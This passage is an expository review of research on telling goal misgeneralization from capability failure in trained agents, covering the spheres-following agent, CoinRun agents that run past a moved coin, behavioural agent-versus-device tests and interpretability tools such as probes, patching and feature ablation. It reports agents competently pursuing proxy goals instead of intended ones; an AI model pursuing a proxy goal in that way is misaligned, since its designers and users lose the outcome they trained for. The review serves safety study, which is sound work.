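# Telling Wrong Goals from Broken Skills Inside a Neural Network

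## Two kinds of failure and the tools for looking inside a network

Neural networks that learn to act, in a game or on a computer, often do badly when conditions differ from their training. In some of these failures, the system loses skill and misreads its surroundings or plans poorly. In others, the system keeps its skills but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The two kinds of failure can look alike from outside. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside networks, have begun to examine whether they look different inside the network.

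One agent from Google DeepMind has failed in both ways. In *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023) trained it to cross a simulated 3D landscape and visit coloured spheres in an order that changes each episode and that the agent has to discover. The agent gets a reward of +1 for entering the correct next sphere and −1 for entering a wrong one. For part of its training it had a scripted partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow this partner and to remember the route after the partner disappeared. Running a correct circuit backwards earns the same reward, but in 1,000 trials every circuit the agent completed ran in the direction its partner had shown.

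Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, then tested the agent under two changed conditions. When they flipped its view vertically, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. When they kept the normal view but gave the agent a partner that always visited the spheres in a wrong order, it steered around obstacles as well as before, but it followed the partner from one wrong sphere to the next and collected penalties, scoring far worse than random movement would have. The agent receives its past rewards as an input, so it had the information to notice the problem. The reward was also correct, since the designers had rewarded the agent only for correct visits and never for following.

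Both changes are *distribution shifts*, differences between the conditions in which a system is trained and used. The *intended goal* is what the designers trained the system to achieve, here visiting the spheres in the right order. A *proxy goal* is a target that coincided with the intended goal in training but later differs from it, such as following the partner. Under the flipped view, the agent had a *capability failure*, meaning that its perception, prediction or planning broke after the shift. With the misleading partner, it had a *goal failure*, meaning that it stayed competent but pursued the proxy. The literature calls these capability misgeneralization and goal misgeneralization.

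Shah and colleagues count a failure as a goal failure only if the system is also capable of the intended goal in the new setting, meaning that a little further tuning would bring out the right performance. The spheres example does not clearly meet this condition. An agent with a misleading partner should stop following it and find the order by trial and error, but Bhoopchand and colleagues report that the agent cannot solve the task without a partner. A sibling agent, trained only in a small empty world, did learn to find the order by experiment. That leaves open whether brief tuning would teach the same skill to the agent that went wrong, so even this textbook goal failure may be partly due to a missing skill.

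### Where the distinction came from

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, described the possibility before anyone had demonstrated it. They imagined an agent that earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. During training, the goals "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent might go to the doors, go to the red objects, or fail to do anything sensible. They were mainly concerned with networks that run their own internal search for good actions, and for these they distinguished the objective the search uses from the objective an observer would infer from the network's behaviour.

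That August, one of the co-authors developed the point in a short note, *2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019). Mikulik proposed measuring how well a system copes with new conditions along two axes, roughly capability and alignment, but conceded that there was no obvious way to quantify either axis.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, using simple video games, and a formal test for it based on behaviour. The paper also identified two preconditions. Training must be varied enough to produce skills that still work after the shift, and some proxy must track the intended goal in training but diverge from it afterwards. Neither condition is demanding, because complicated environments contain many proxies.

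Shah and colleagues widened the definition to any learning system and dropped the requirement of an internal objective. Under their definition, which is now in common use, behaviour in the new setting only has to fit some other goal, and the network need not represent that goal anywhere. Two agents could therefore both meet the definition with quite different internal mechanisms. Researchers have to look inside networks to find out whether goal failures have an *internal signature*, a pattern in activations or circuits that accompanies one kind of failure and not the other.

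The diagnosis matters because fixing one failure can make the other worse. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) consider an agent that plans with two learned models. A transition model, p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁), predicts the next state from the current state and an action, and a reward model, p(rₜ | sₜ), scores the predicted states. A better transition model helps if the agent fails because its predictions are poor, but if the reward model is biased, the same improvement makes the agent better at pursuing the wrong goal. A spheres agent with sharper perception and faster routes would collect its penalties sooner. Mikulik concluded that, for some systems, total confusion in a new situation may be preferable to competence.

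Anyone testing a remedy therefore needs to know which failure has occurred. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) checks this by reporting the agents' reward on levels where the intended and proxy goals agree, and their proxy reward on levels where the goals conflict. An agent that scores well on both has kept its skills, so low true reward on the conflicting levels suggests that it has the wrong goal.

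### Three places where an agent can go wrong

Some agents are built from separate models with different jobs. Ngo and colleagues describe PlaNet, a 2018 agent with three learned models: one estimates the current state from the agent's observations, one predicts what an action will lead to, and one estimates reward. To choose an action, PlaNet generates many candidate action sequences, predicts where each would lead, adds up the estimated rewards, and refines the candidates towards the best. If PlaNet failed, an engineer could check each model in turn to look for the cause.

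Many agents are a single network with no such labelled parts. A reasonable working hypothesis is that the network still does the same three jobs somewhere inside, and that a fault in each leaves a different trace.

| Job | What a fault should look like inside | How it might appear in the spheres world |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving | Activations carry a wrong fact about the surroundings, or lack a needed one. The actions make sense given that wrong picture, and correcting it restores good behaviour. | The flipped view produces activations that normally go with a wall, where the ground is open. |
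| Predicting or planning | The facts and the target are right, but the forecast of what follows is wrong or the plan stops too early. | The network registers the obstacle and the next sphere, and settles on a route that cannot get past. |
| Selecting a target | Facts and forecasts are right, but the activity that steers the agent tracks the proxy. Changing that activity redirects an agent that is otherwise skilled. | The partner's position drives movement, whatever rewards arrive. |

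On this scheme, the first two rows are capability failures and the last is a goal failure. The scheme makes finer distinctions than behaviour alone usually reveals. For example, an agent stuck at the top of a map could have misread the map, or read it correctly and planned badly. The scheme could also be wrong. Commenters under Mikulik's note doubted that there is a principled way to divide an imperfect agent into planning and preferences. The hypothesis is useful only if evidence from real networks fits it.

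### The parts of a network

A network computes in *layers*. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using weights set during training, and passes the results to the next layer. The number a unit in a layer produces for a given input is its *activation*. In an agent that plays a video game from screen images, an early layer might respond to edges and a later one to whole objects such as enemies.

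Networks that process images usually begin with convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the whole image. Each filter produces a grid of activations called a *channel*, with one activation for each position. If a filter responds to walls, its channel looks like a rough map of the walls. The network that Shah and colleagues trained on CoinRun, a simple platform game, has three convolutional sections with 64, 128 and 128 channels, followed by a memory of 256 units.

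After the memory, that network splits into two branches. The *policy output* (the actor) gives a probability for each available action. The *value output* (the critic) estimates the reward still to come, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where γ is slightly below 1 so that later rewards count for less. Comparing the two can reveal a predicted loss that has no effect on where the agent goes. For example, the value estimate might fall each time the spheres agent nears a wrong sphere while the policy keeps it on course.

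### Tools for reading activations

A *minimal pair* is two inputs that differ in one relevant feature and as little else as possible, so that any consistent difference in response must come from that feature. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, used such pairs to test how GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, navigated grids written out as text. Both grids in a pair had two equally short routes to the goal, but one grid also had a useless key on one of the routes. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, compared with about half if it had no preference between the routes. It reached the goal slightly less often with the key present (71.4% against 75.5%), but over 100 pairs a difference that small could be chance. Researchers can compare activations in the same way as moves.

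A *probe* is a small model trained to read a chosen property from a network's activations. Bhoopchand and colleagues trained one to tell from the spheres agent's memory whether the partner was present. They used it to find what they call a social neuron, whose activation changes sharply when the partner leaves. Using a different method, they also found a "goal neuron" that fires while the agent is inside a sphere. Despite its name, this neuron indicates the agent's location and is not evidence of what the agent is aiming for, because it fires regardless of the reward the agent receives.

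Probes can also test the perception row of the table. Arghal and colleagues trained one to reconstruct the whole grid, cell by cell, from the language model's activations, then checked whether the model's wrong moves would have been right on the reconstructed grid. On average, 57.9% would have been. Taken at face value, this means more than half of the errors came from a faulty picture of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

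The figure calls for some caution because the probe labelled only about 70% of cells correctly. On an open grid, two of the four possible moves often lie on a shortest path, so a bad map will sometimes agree with a bad move by chance. The share also fell from 88.4% on nearly open grids to 37.4% on the densest mazes. Planning could fail more often in mazes, but the drop could also reflect the probe's poor accuracy at identifying walls, which matter most in mazes.

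Accuracy also depends on the power of the probe. A linear probe, which can only take a weighted sum of activations, reached 39.1% accuracy on grids 11 cells wide, while a small neural network used as a probe reached 75.7%. A stronger probe finds more, but it is also more capable of computing an answer that the original network never computed.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a large dictionary of patterns, under a penalty that keeps only a few patterns active at a time. Researchers don't have to choose a property to look for in advance. They use sparse autoencoders because a single unit can respond to several unrelated things, whereas a dictionary pattern (a *feature*) is often easier to name. For example, one feature in a language model might be active on passages about keys and on little else. People name features by inspecting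 the examples that activate them most, and these names can be wrong.

### Tools for changing activations

These methods show what information is present, but a network can carry information it never uses. To find out whether an activation matters, researchers perform an *intervention*, in which they change the activation during a run and observe what happens.

*Resampling* replaces an activation with one from another input, or with a random draw from its usual range. This removes the information while keeping the value plausible. In a small example from *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), the preprint on the spheres agent, the researchers replaced the social neurons with random values, then replaced everything except the social neurons, and each time measured how well the probe could still detect the partner. This locates the information but does not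 show that the agent steers by it, because the researchers measured the probe's answers, not the agent's movements.

*Editing* sets activations to chosen values. In a maze, a researcher might raise the activations that normally mark a target at a spot without one, and see whether the agent goes there. *Patching* copies activations from a run on one member of a minimal pair into a run on the other. If copying activations from the grid with the key into a run on the grid without it makes the model head for the missing key, those activations are part of the cause.

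Such tests often show weaker effects than the probe results suggest. Arghal and colleagues patched in activations from grids where they had moved the agent or the goal. The model's choice of moves changed only when they patched every layer at once, either at the text describing the grid or immediately before the answer. Patching a single layer at the positions where their probes had decoded the map had no effect.

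## Telling the failures apart by behaviour in a gridworld

The easiest way to diagnose a failure is to watch where the agent goes and judge whether it seems to be heading toward something. Langosco and colleagues turned that judgement into a calculation, using a method that Orseau, McGill and Legg proposed in *Agents and Devices* (2018).

The method builds on an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. People can explain a system by its mechanism or by crediting it with beliefs and goals, and they tend to use whichever predicts it better. Orseau and colleagues call a system a *device* when they describe it as a direct mapping from inputs to outputs, and an *agent* when they describe it by the goal it optimises. The label depends on which description works better, not on what the mechanism contains. A falling stone is best treated as a device, because Newton's laws predict its curved path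 and "it wants to reach the ground" does not. A Go network that picks moves without any search is reactive, but it is better treated as an agent, because "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than its list of weights. For a thermostat, the two descriptions are about equally simple.

### The two mixtures

A *trajectory*, τ, is the sequence of positions and moves in one run. The method compares the probability of τ if an agent produced it with its probability if a device did. Since nobody knows which goal or device to assume, each probability is a *mixture*, a weighted average over many candidate goals or devices. Each candidate's weight, η, is its prior, or how plausible it was before anyone saw the trajectory.

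p(τ | agent) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summing over candidate goals R

p(τ | device) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summing over candidate devices d

For a device, p(τ | d) is the probability that the rule d produces that path. For an agent, we need a model of how a goal leads to behaviour. A popular choice is the maximum-entropy model, p(τ | R) ∝ exp(R(τ)), where R(τ) is the total reward the path earns under goal R. Each extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as probable, and paths with equal reward are equally probable. The model allows for mistakes, but mistakes that lose a lot of reward are rare.

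Under Definition 2.1 in Langosco and colleagues, a policy π undergoes goal misgeneralization if its reward in the new environment is low and if p(τ | agent) > p(τ | device) on average over the trajectories it produces there. Such a policy fails at the intended task, but its paths look more like the pursuit of some goal than like a set of fixed reactions. To find out which goal it is pursuing, one updates the prior: η(R | τ) ∝ p(τ | R) η(R).

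The maximum-entropy model is sensitive to the units of reward. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, consider a mouse that always walks towards the cheese, with a reward of +1 for getting it and −1 otherwise. The model gives the mouse's choice a log-probability of −0.13. Doubling both rewards changes this to −0.018, although the mouse's goal is the same. The device model's score does not change, so the choice of units could decide a close case. Langosco and colleagues avoided this by modelling an agent that takes a best move with probability 1 − ε and some other move otherwise. They averaged over every ε from 0 to 1, so only the ranking of the moves matters.

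### The gridworld numbers

The test used a 20 × 20 grid. Each candidate goal was to reach one particular square, and every accessible square started out equally likely to be the goal. A device could react only to its last move and to the type of cell in front of it. The trajectories came from a script, not from trained networks.

| Trajectory | How the script made it | −log p(τ \| agent) | −log p(τ \| device) | Printed probability of an agent |
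|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | Shortest path to a fixed goal | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal failure | The goal has moved; shortest path to its old square | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | Random moves for 50 steps, unless the path meets a memorised route and follows it | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust | Shortest path to the goal, wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

Lower scores mean a better fit. With equal priors of ½ on "agent" and "device", Bayes' rule gives

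p(agent | τ) = 1 / (1 + e^(A − D)),

where A and D are the agent and device scores. For the goal failure, A − D is −15.9. The path is about eight million times as probable under the agent mixture, and the posterior is above 0.999999. For the capability failure, A − D is 3, which gives 1 / (1 + 20.1), or 0.047. The printed 0.0674 corresponds to a difference of 2.63. Rounding is enough to explain the gap, since scores that round to 72 and 69 can differ by anything from 2 to 4, and the posterior could then lie anywhere between 0.018 and 0.12.

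The goal failure and the robust policy get the same posterior, so only the reward separates them. The capability verdict is also weaker than it looks, because the device score is almost exactly what 50 random choices among four moves would get (50 × ln 4, or 69.3). The device mixture captured essentially no pattern in the path and was favoured only because the agent mixture did slightly worse. Similarly, Orseau and colleagues found that a random walk of 100 steps scored 141.6 as a device and 144.1 as an agent, for a device probability of 0.92. A "device" verdict can therefore mean either a rigid routine or plain noise.

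The researchers scripted the paths to fit the categories, so the experiment shows that the arithmetic works on clear cases, but not how often real failures are that clear.

### Capability as quick tuning

Definition 2.1 does not include Shah and colleagues' requirement that the system be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. They consider a model capable if someone can tune it to do the task well there quickly, compared with teaching it from scratch. This tuning could involve rewording a prompt or training on a few examples.

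Their toy example is an assistant that books flights by weighing cost, number of stops and whether a flight is at night. Anyone can reset its three weights, so it is capable of choosing the most expensive flight, but it can't choose the itinerary with the fewest daytime flights because it has no feature that counts them.

How quick is "quickly"? Shah and colleagues call their definition provisional, and Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, complain that the field measures capabilities without having examined the notion. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, offer a unit. Their measure is

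EDL = Σ ℓᵢ − nL,

where ℓᵢ is the model's loss on the i-th training example just before it learns from that example, n is the number of examples, and L is the final model's average loss on new ones. In bits, this is roughly how much generalizable information the tuning put into the model. Suppose a network guesses among four moves, at a cost of 2 bits each, and after tuning almost never errs. If the guessing stops after 5 examples, the network has absorbed about 10 bits. If it lasts for 5,000, the figure is about 10,000. The two networks could behave identically before tuning, which is why Donoway and colleagues want a measure that looks at the whole course of learning. Someone still has to choose the threshold.

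### Levels that can reveal a proxy goal

Neither test can expose a proxy goal in a setting where pursuing it also achieves the intended goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* defines a level as *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal. A level is *C-distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than C short of the best possible reward under the intended goal. In a *proxy-distinguishing distribution shift*, the fraction of distinguishing levels rises from α in training to β in deployment, and all other levels are non-distinguishing.

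The worrying case has α near 0 and β near 1. Suppose rewards are scaled between 0 and 1, and training stops at any policy within ε of the best. The paper proves that if α ≤ ε, one such policy is optimal for the proxy in deployment but falls more than βC short of the best true reward. In one of its experiments, a mouse learned to find cheese that was usually in a corner of a maze. Standard training produced goal failures until roughly 10% of the training levels were distinguishing.

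These definitions describe environments, so they are not enough to classify a failure. They help a tester choose levels, but a poor score on a non-distinguishing level could come from either lost skill or a proxy nobody has thought of.

### One path, two verdicts

The agents-and-devices test and the quick-tuning test can give different results for the same trajectory. For example, an agent might be trained in mazes with exactly one route between any two squares, with the goal always on the same square. The designers then move the goal. The agent, already facing right, goes four squares right, four up and four right, and arrives at the old goal square. At both turns it could have gone straight on.

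The formulas in Orseau and colleagues are simple enough to apply by hand:

- **Agent:** The old goal square is one of about 400 candidates, so its prior is 1/400. Averaged over ε, a faultless path of 12 moves has probability 1/13. The product is 1/5,200, and other candidate goals can only add to it.
- **Device:** Facing right with an open square ahead, the system went on seven times and turned once, which has probability 1/1,320. Facing up, it went on three times and turned once, which has probability 1/140. The product is 1/184,800.

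The agent mixture is favoured by about 36 to 1, which gives it a posterior probability of 0.97. The true reward is zero, so this is a goal failure under Definition 2.1.

Suppose that in training the network never needed the marker that shows where the goal is, and its early layers discard it. To reach a moved goal, the network would first have to learn to detect the marker, much as the flight assistant would need a new feature. If that takes about as long as learning the task from scratch, the network is not capable of the intended goal, and Shah and colleagues would call this a capability failure. A second network might detect the marker but still head for the old square. If a few examples were enough to redirect it, the same twelve moves would be a goal failure.

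The second definition is more useful for choosing a repair, because the two networks need different repairs. But it does not test behaviour alone, since the tester has to retrain the network to get an answer.

### Where behaviour runs out

Whether the test classifies a system as an agent or a device depends on which goals the tester allows. Orseau and colleagues used a grid with four coloured balloons as the possible goals. In one trajectory, the system heads for one balloon, turns away before reaching it and goes to another. The device score is 64.5, compared with 92.1 for an agent with a single fixed goal and 30.3 for an agent that may occasionally switch goals, where lower scores mean a better fit. The odds therefore favour a device by about a trillion to one if the prior excludes switching, but favour an agent even more strongly if the prior includes it.

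A prior over goals can also be too broad. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any deterministic policy perfectly pursues the goal of making exactly the moves it makes. But a system may look aimless if the tester leaves out the variable it is aiming at. Langosco and colleagues concede that a useful prior is generally hard to define.

The computation also grows quickly with the complexity of the environment. In a small grid, a program can work out the best move from every square for each of 400 goals. In a video game, the comparison requires knowing how a competent player would pursue each candidate goal. Langosco and colleagues mention training a new agent for every goal and collecting its trajectories, but call this intractable. One of their training runs took about 30 GPU-hours, so 400 goals would take about 12,000 GPU-hours, and a game played from pixels has far more conceivable goals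 than that.

Some competent behaviour serves no goal on the tester's list. One trajectory in *Agents and Devices* follows the walls of the grid, turning whenever a wall is ahead. It scores 20.1 as a device and 45.6 as an agent. If such a system earned low reward after a shift, Definition 2.1 would not count it as a goal failure, even though it perceives walls and turns correctly. But one could also describe it as having the goal of avoiding walls, and Shah and colleagues' looser definition might then count it as a goal failure.

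Misperception causes the opposite error, because it can produce a perfectly directed path. Suppose an agent in an open room has the right goal but perceives it three squares to the left of its true position. The agent walks straight to the wrong square, so it looks as if it has a proxy goal. The quick-tuning test might give the same wrong result, since a few examples could be enough to correct the offset. Langosco and colleagues introduce goal misgeneralization with an agent that "might not recognize the coin" in a new place, which describes a perceptual fault.

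More trials would expose an error this regular. If the tester moved the goal around, the agent would always stop the same distance from it. Other cases stay ambiguous. Arghal and colleagues gave their language model grids containing a key but no door, so the key was useless. The model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. It may have treated the key as a target or wrongly predicted that it would need the key later. The researchers suspect that the model learned from text to associate keys with progress in games, which would fit either explanation. More runs of the same kind would not show which explanation is right, and a mathematical proof shows that behaviour alone cannot in general separate an agent's reward from its planning.

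### What internal evidence would have to add

Three different networks could have produced the twelve-move path. One cannot detect the goal marker. Another detects it but heads for the old square. In a third, the activations indicate a goal on the old square when the marker is somewhere else.

Comparing two gridworlds that differ only in the marker's position would help to tell the networks apart. The first network's activations should be the same in both. The second network's activations should differ, and a probe should recover the marker's true position, but its moves should stay the same. In the third network, a probe for the marker's position should return the old square. Editing that activity to encode the true position should make the third network go to the goal. The same edit should have no effect on the second network, which already encodes the position correctly. Redirecting the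 second network would require changing whatever activity encodes the old square as its destination.

The results would also have to hold in mazes other than the ones where the researchers found the activity. MacDermott and colleagues saw this as the main appeal of looking inside the network. A behavioural score can change merely because a system spends its time in different places, but knowing the learned algorithm might make it possible to tell which variables the system is aiming at under any shift. In 2024 they judged interpretability too immature to provide that knowledge.

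## CoinRun agents that ignore the coin and agents that misread obstacles

In the gridworld, a network that cannot detect the goal marker takes the same path as one that detects it and heads elsewhere. The same problem arises with agents trained on CoinRun, a game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin while crossing lava and dodging buzzsaws and moving enemies. A program generates the levels at random, so memorising a few routes is not enough. Researchers have used the game to study agents that run past a coin in an unusual place, and agents that die because they fail to detect an obstacle.

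### Running past the coin

Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The coin was the only source of reward, and reaching it ended the level. They tested the agents with the coin in a random accessible place. The agents still got past the obstacles, but generally ran to the end of the level without going for the coin.

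The agents often collected the moved coin anyway, because it lay in their path. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment, and their agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels. A crude policy that moved and jumped to the right at random got it in 55.50%. The researchers attributed the difference to the trained agent's skill at staying alive. In one level, the agent reached the end and kept jumping against the wall with the coin in view behind it.

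Small changes to training largely prevent the failure. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agents missed it far less often. Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position within the rightmost fifth of the level, and their agent learned to collect coins anywhere. In ordinary training, the agent never had to distinguish the coin from the end of the level.

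### What the critic's estimates follow

Langosco and colleagues then examined the value output, or critic. They compared its estimates on 950 images from different stages of levels, some with a coin in view and some without. The coin made no significant difference at any stage, including the end. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, but that alone is not informative, since a critic that valued only coins would have learned to predict one there.

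They also made *attribution maps*, which show how strongly each part of the image influences an output. For each pixel, they calculated how much the value estimate would change if the pixel changed slightly. The end wall had a large influence, and the coin, enemies and buzzsaws occasionally did too. The maps were hard to interpret in detail (buzzsaws sometimes seemed to raise the estimate, for example), so the researchers considered only the strength of each influence, not its direction. They concluded that the wall appeared to matter more than the coin, but that the coin might still matter somewhat.

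In a final test, the researchers made the end wall passable. In a typical run, the critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin would have been in training. But in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. If it had been following the critic's estimate, it would have stopped at the peak or come back after passing through the wall.

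### How actor and critic can hold different proxies

The policy output (the actor) and the critic had therefore learned different proxies. The actor's choices fit "move right", while the critic's estimates fit "be at the wall". The two can differ because the critic helps train the actor but does not choose its moves.

Langosco and colleagues trained their agents with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that makes an action more likely if it turned out better than the critic expected. In its simplest form, the measure of "better than expected" is

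A = r + γV(next) − V(now),

where r is the immediate reward, V is the critic's estimate and γ is 0.999. Before the agent reaches the coin, r is zero. If a step to the right raises the estimate from 0.90 to 0.92, then A is about 0.019, and the algorithm makes that step more likely in similar situations. Over many levels, a critic whose estimates rise towards the wall can teach an actor to go right.

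In training, the level ended when the agent reached the coin beside the wall, so the agent never had to learn to stop there with its actor or to evaluate positions past the wall with its critic. The actor's and critic's outputs agreed in the situations training covered but diverged on the other side of the wall. Langosco and colleagues call the actor's target a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy".

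They suggest that the two outputs have different inductive biases, meaning they tend to learn different patterns from the same experience. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) give some support for this in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained PPO agents with separate actor and critic networks on Procgen, the suite of games that includes the version of CoinRun Langosco and colleagues used. Compared with a shared network, the critic's activations held 35% more information about which training level the agent was in, and the actor's held 20% less. The critic's activations also held much more information about how one moment leads to the next.

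These figures do not apply directly to Langosco's agents, whose separate actor and critic branches shared a convolutional network. Both branches had access to any information about the coin that survived the convolutional layers, so their disagreement at the wall must come from how they used the shared network's output.

This makes it harder to infer an agent's goal from its value output, which in this case would have wrongly predicted where the agent would go.

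### Tracing deaths to missed obstacles

The best internal evidence on lost skill in CoinRun comes from *Understanding RL Vision* (2020). Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues trained a network for about 2 billion timesteps on the original version of the game, with the coin in its usual place. The network had five convolutional layers and no memory, so it chose each action from a single 64 × 64 pixel image. It failed about one level in 200.

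To find out what the network was responding to, they worked with the 32 channels of its third convolutional layer. They calculated how much each activation contributed to the value estimate:

contribution = a × ∫₀¹ (∂V/∂a at αA) dα.

Here A is the full set of activations in the layer and a is one of them. The integral averages the estimate's sensitivity to a as all the activations grow together from zero to their actual values. The contributions add up to the network's actual estimate minus the estimate it would give if every activation in the layer were zero. The researchers then grouped channels that tended to contribute together. Several groups matched objects in the game, such as buzzsaws, coins and enemies moving left.

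With these features displayed over the game, they went through some failed levels step by step and described three of them. In one, an enemy passed in front of a buzzsaw and hid it. The agent, already in the air, drifted too far right, and the buzzsaw reappeared too late for the agent to avoid it. In another, the platform the agent was going to land on moved out of view below the screen, and the agent fell short. In the last, the agent pressed "down" to delay a jump, which made it step off a box and onto an enemy.

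With the hidden buzzsaw and the vanished platform, the image lacked information the network needed, and without a memory, the network could not recover it from earlier frames. These are perceptual failures only in a limited sense, because the network did not misread the image. The step off the box looks more like an error in choosing an action. Hilton and colleagues add that bad luck often contributed, because the agent samples its actions from the policy's probabilities.

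They also found two cases where the network responded to objects that were not there. In one, it mistook a curved yellow-brown shape next to a wall for a coin, and its estimated chance of success rose from 95% to 98%. In the other, it mistook the crouching agent for a buzzsaw, and the estimate fell from 94% to 85%. Each error lasted one timestep and did not affect the agent's behaviour. None of the deaths they described came from an imagined obstacle.

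### Blinding the agent to one obstacle

Hilton and colleagues then tested whether the agent relied on the features they had found. They edited the network's weights so that later layers could no longer receive a chosen feature. If v is the pattern of channel activations that makes up the feature, the edit multiplies the next layer's weights by

P = I − vvᵀ/‖v‖²,

where I is the identity matrix. This removes the part of the activity that lies along v and leaves the rest unchanged. Each feature was mostly a single channel, so the edit was close to disconnecting that channel. They ran each version of the network on 10,000 levels and recorded what the agent had hit when it failed.

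| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other causes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original network, buzzsaws invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Removing the buzzsaw feature made deaths from buzzsaws about 34 times as common, while other deaths hardly changed. Removing the feature for left-moving enemies also caused some deaths from right-moving ones, perhaps because enemies can change direction.

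The edit only partly blinded the agent to buzzsaws. Making the buzzsaws invisible raised buzzsaw deaths to 32.20%, and the edit produced an increase about 39% as large. Repeating the edit brought this to around 50% before the agent's other abilities suffered. The network must have other ways to detect buzzsaws, so finding one feature for an object does not reveal everything the network represents about it.

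### Lost skill on unfamiliar levels

The deaths and the edits do not quite fit this report's definition of a capability failure, because the levels came from the same generator as the training levels and, in the blinding experiment, the researchers caused the damage themselves. Langosco and colleagues show a clearer example in their conference slides, where they change the contrast of the agent's view but do not examine the agent's activations.

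Another experiment by Hilton and colleagues comes closer to combining a real shift with internal evidence. Networks trained on 100 levels completed more than 99.9% of those levels but only 62% to 64% of new ones. Networks trained on 100,000 levels completed about 99% of new levels.

Two researchers judged how many of each network's features made sense, for example by consistently picking out the same kind of object. On average, about 20% did in networks trained on 100 levels and 84% in networks trained on 100,000. In one network trained on 100 levels, the features responded to irrelevant background objects, and the value estimate rose smoothly through the level, as if the network had memorised how many steps remained.

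This could be an internal sign of lost skill, where a network fails on new levels because it never learned to pick out the objects that matter. The evidence is rough, since one researcher scored one of the networks at 52.5% and the other scored it at 8.75%. The trend was also uneven, because networks trained on 1,000 levels did better on new levels than those trained on 100, but their features scored slightly worse.

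The evidence about missed obstacles is stronger than the evidence about the ignored coin. Hilton and colleagues changed a specific part of a network and produced a specific failure. Langosco and colleagues changed the game and compared the network's outputs, which showed that the actor and critic followed different proxies but did not identify the activations responsible. They did not, for example, remove a "move right" feature and check whether the agent turned back for the coin.

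### Did the agent fail to see the coin?

Langosco and colleagues write that an agent "might not recognize the coin," which, taken literally, would make ignoring the coin a failure of perception. Unlike an agent that cannot see buzzsaws and runs into them, an agent that cannot see coins can still look skilled, because it gets past every obstacle on its way to the wrong place.

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) provide the most direct evidence that the agent does not see the coin in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They trained an agent with the coin at the end of the level, then let it hand control to an expert agent that had trained with coins in random places. At first, the agent handed over control whenever it was unsure which action to take, which happened mostly at the far right wall and rarely when it passed the coin.

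Trinh and colleagues next trained two policies to decide when the expert should take over. The one that saw the game image called the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other, which saw only the activations in the original agent's second-to-last layer, called the expert 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% without, mostly near ledges. Many coins in its training levels were on ledges, so asking for help there was a good strategy even for a policy that couldn't detect coins. They conclude that the original agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all.

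The experiment does not establish that conclusion. By the second-to-last layer, a network may have discarded information it does not need for choosing an action, so the coin could still be represented in earlier layers. The helper policy also did not need to look for coins once it had found a strategy that worked, so the activations might have contained information about the coin that it never learned to use.

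Other results suggest that the network detects the coin to some degree. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent would miss the coin if the coin were invisible. Even the agents that had always trained with the coin at the end of the level missed it less often than that. The visible coin must have affected their movements, though it may have disrupted them rather than drawn the agents toward it.

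The network that Hilton and colleagues studied also had a feature that responded strongly to coins. When researchers later ran this network on levels with moved coins, it ignored them and went right. A network can therefore have a coin detector and still not pursue the coin. It is less clear how well the detector worked on the altered levels, where several features responded to coins but some also responded to buzzsaws or coloured ground. The graphics in those levels differed slightly from the training graphics, which may have contributed.

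The network's design suggests how it could detect a coin without using that information. The agent is always in the centre of the image, and in training the coin was always to its right, so coins never appeared in the left half. A convolutional filter that responds to coins on the right should also respond to them on the left. But the later, fully connected layers have separate weights for each position. In training, they never received a coin signal from the left half, so they could not learn how to use one. This might explain the agent that kept jumping against the wall with the coin behind it.

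Even a strong response to the coin in training would not show that the agent was aiming for it. Hilton and colleagues point out that coins and long walls always appear together at the end of a level. Suppose the value estimate should rise by 2% when they come into view. The network could add 1% for each, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. Both solutions give the same estimate in training, but they give different estimates if someone moves the coin away from the wall.

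### Measurements that could settle the question

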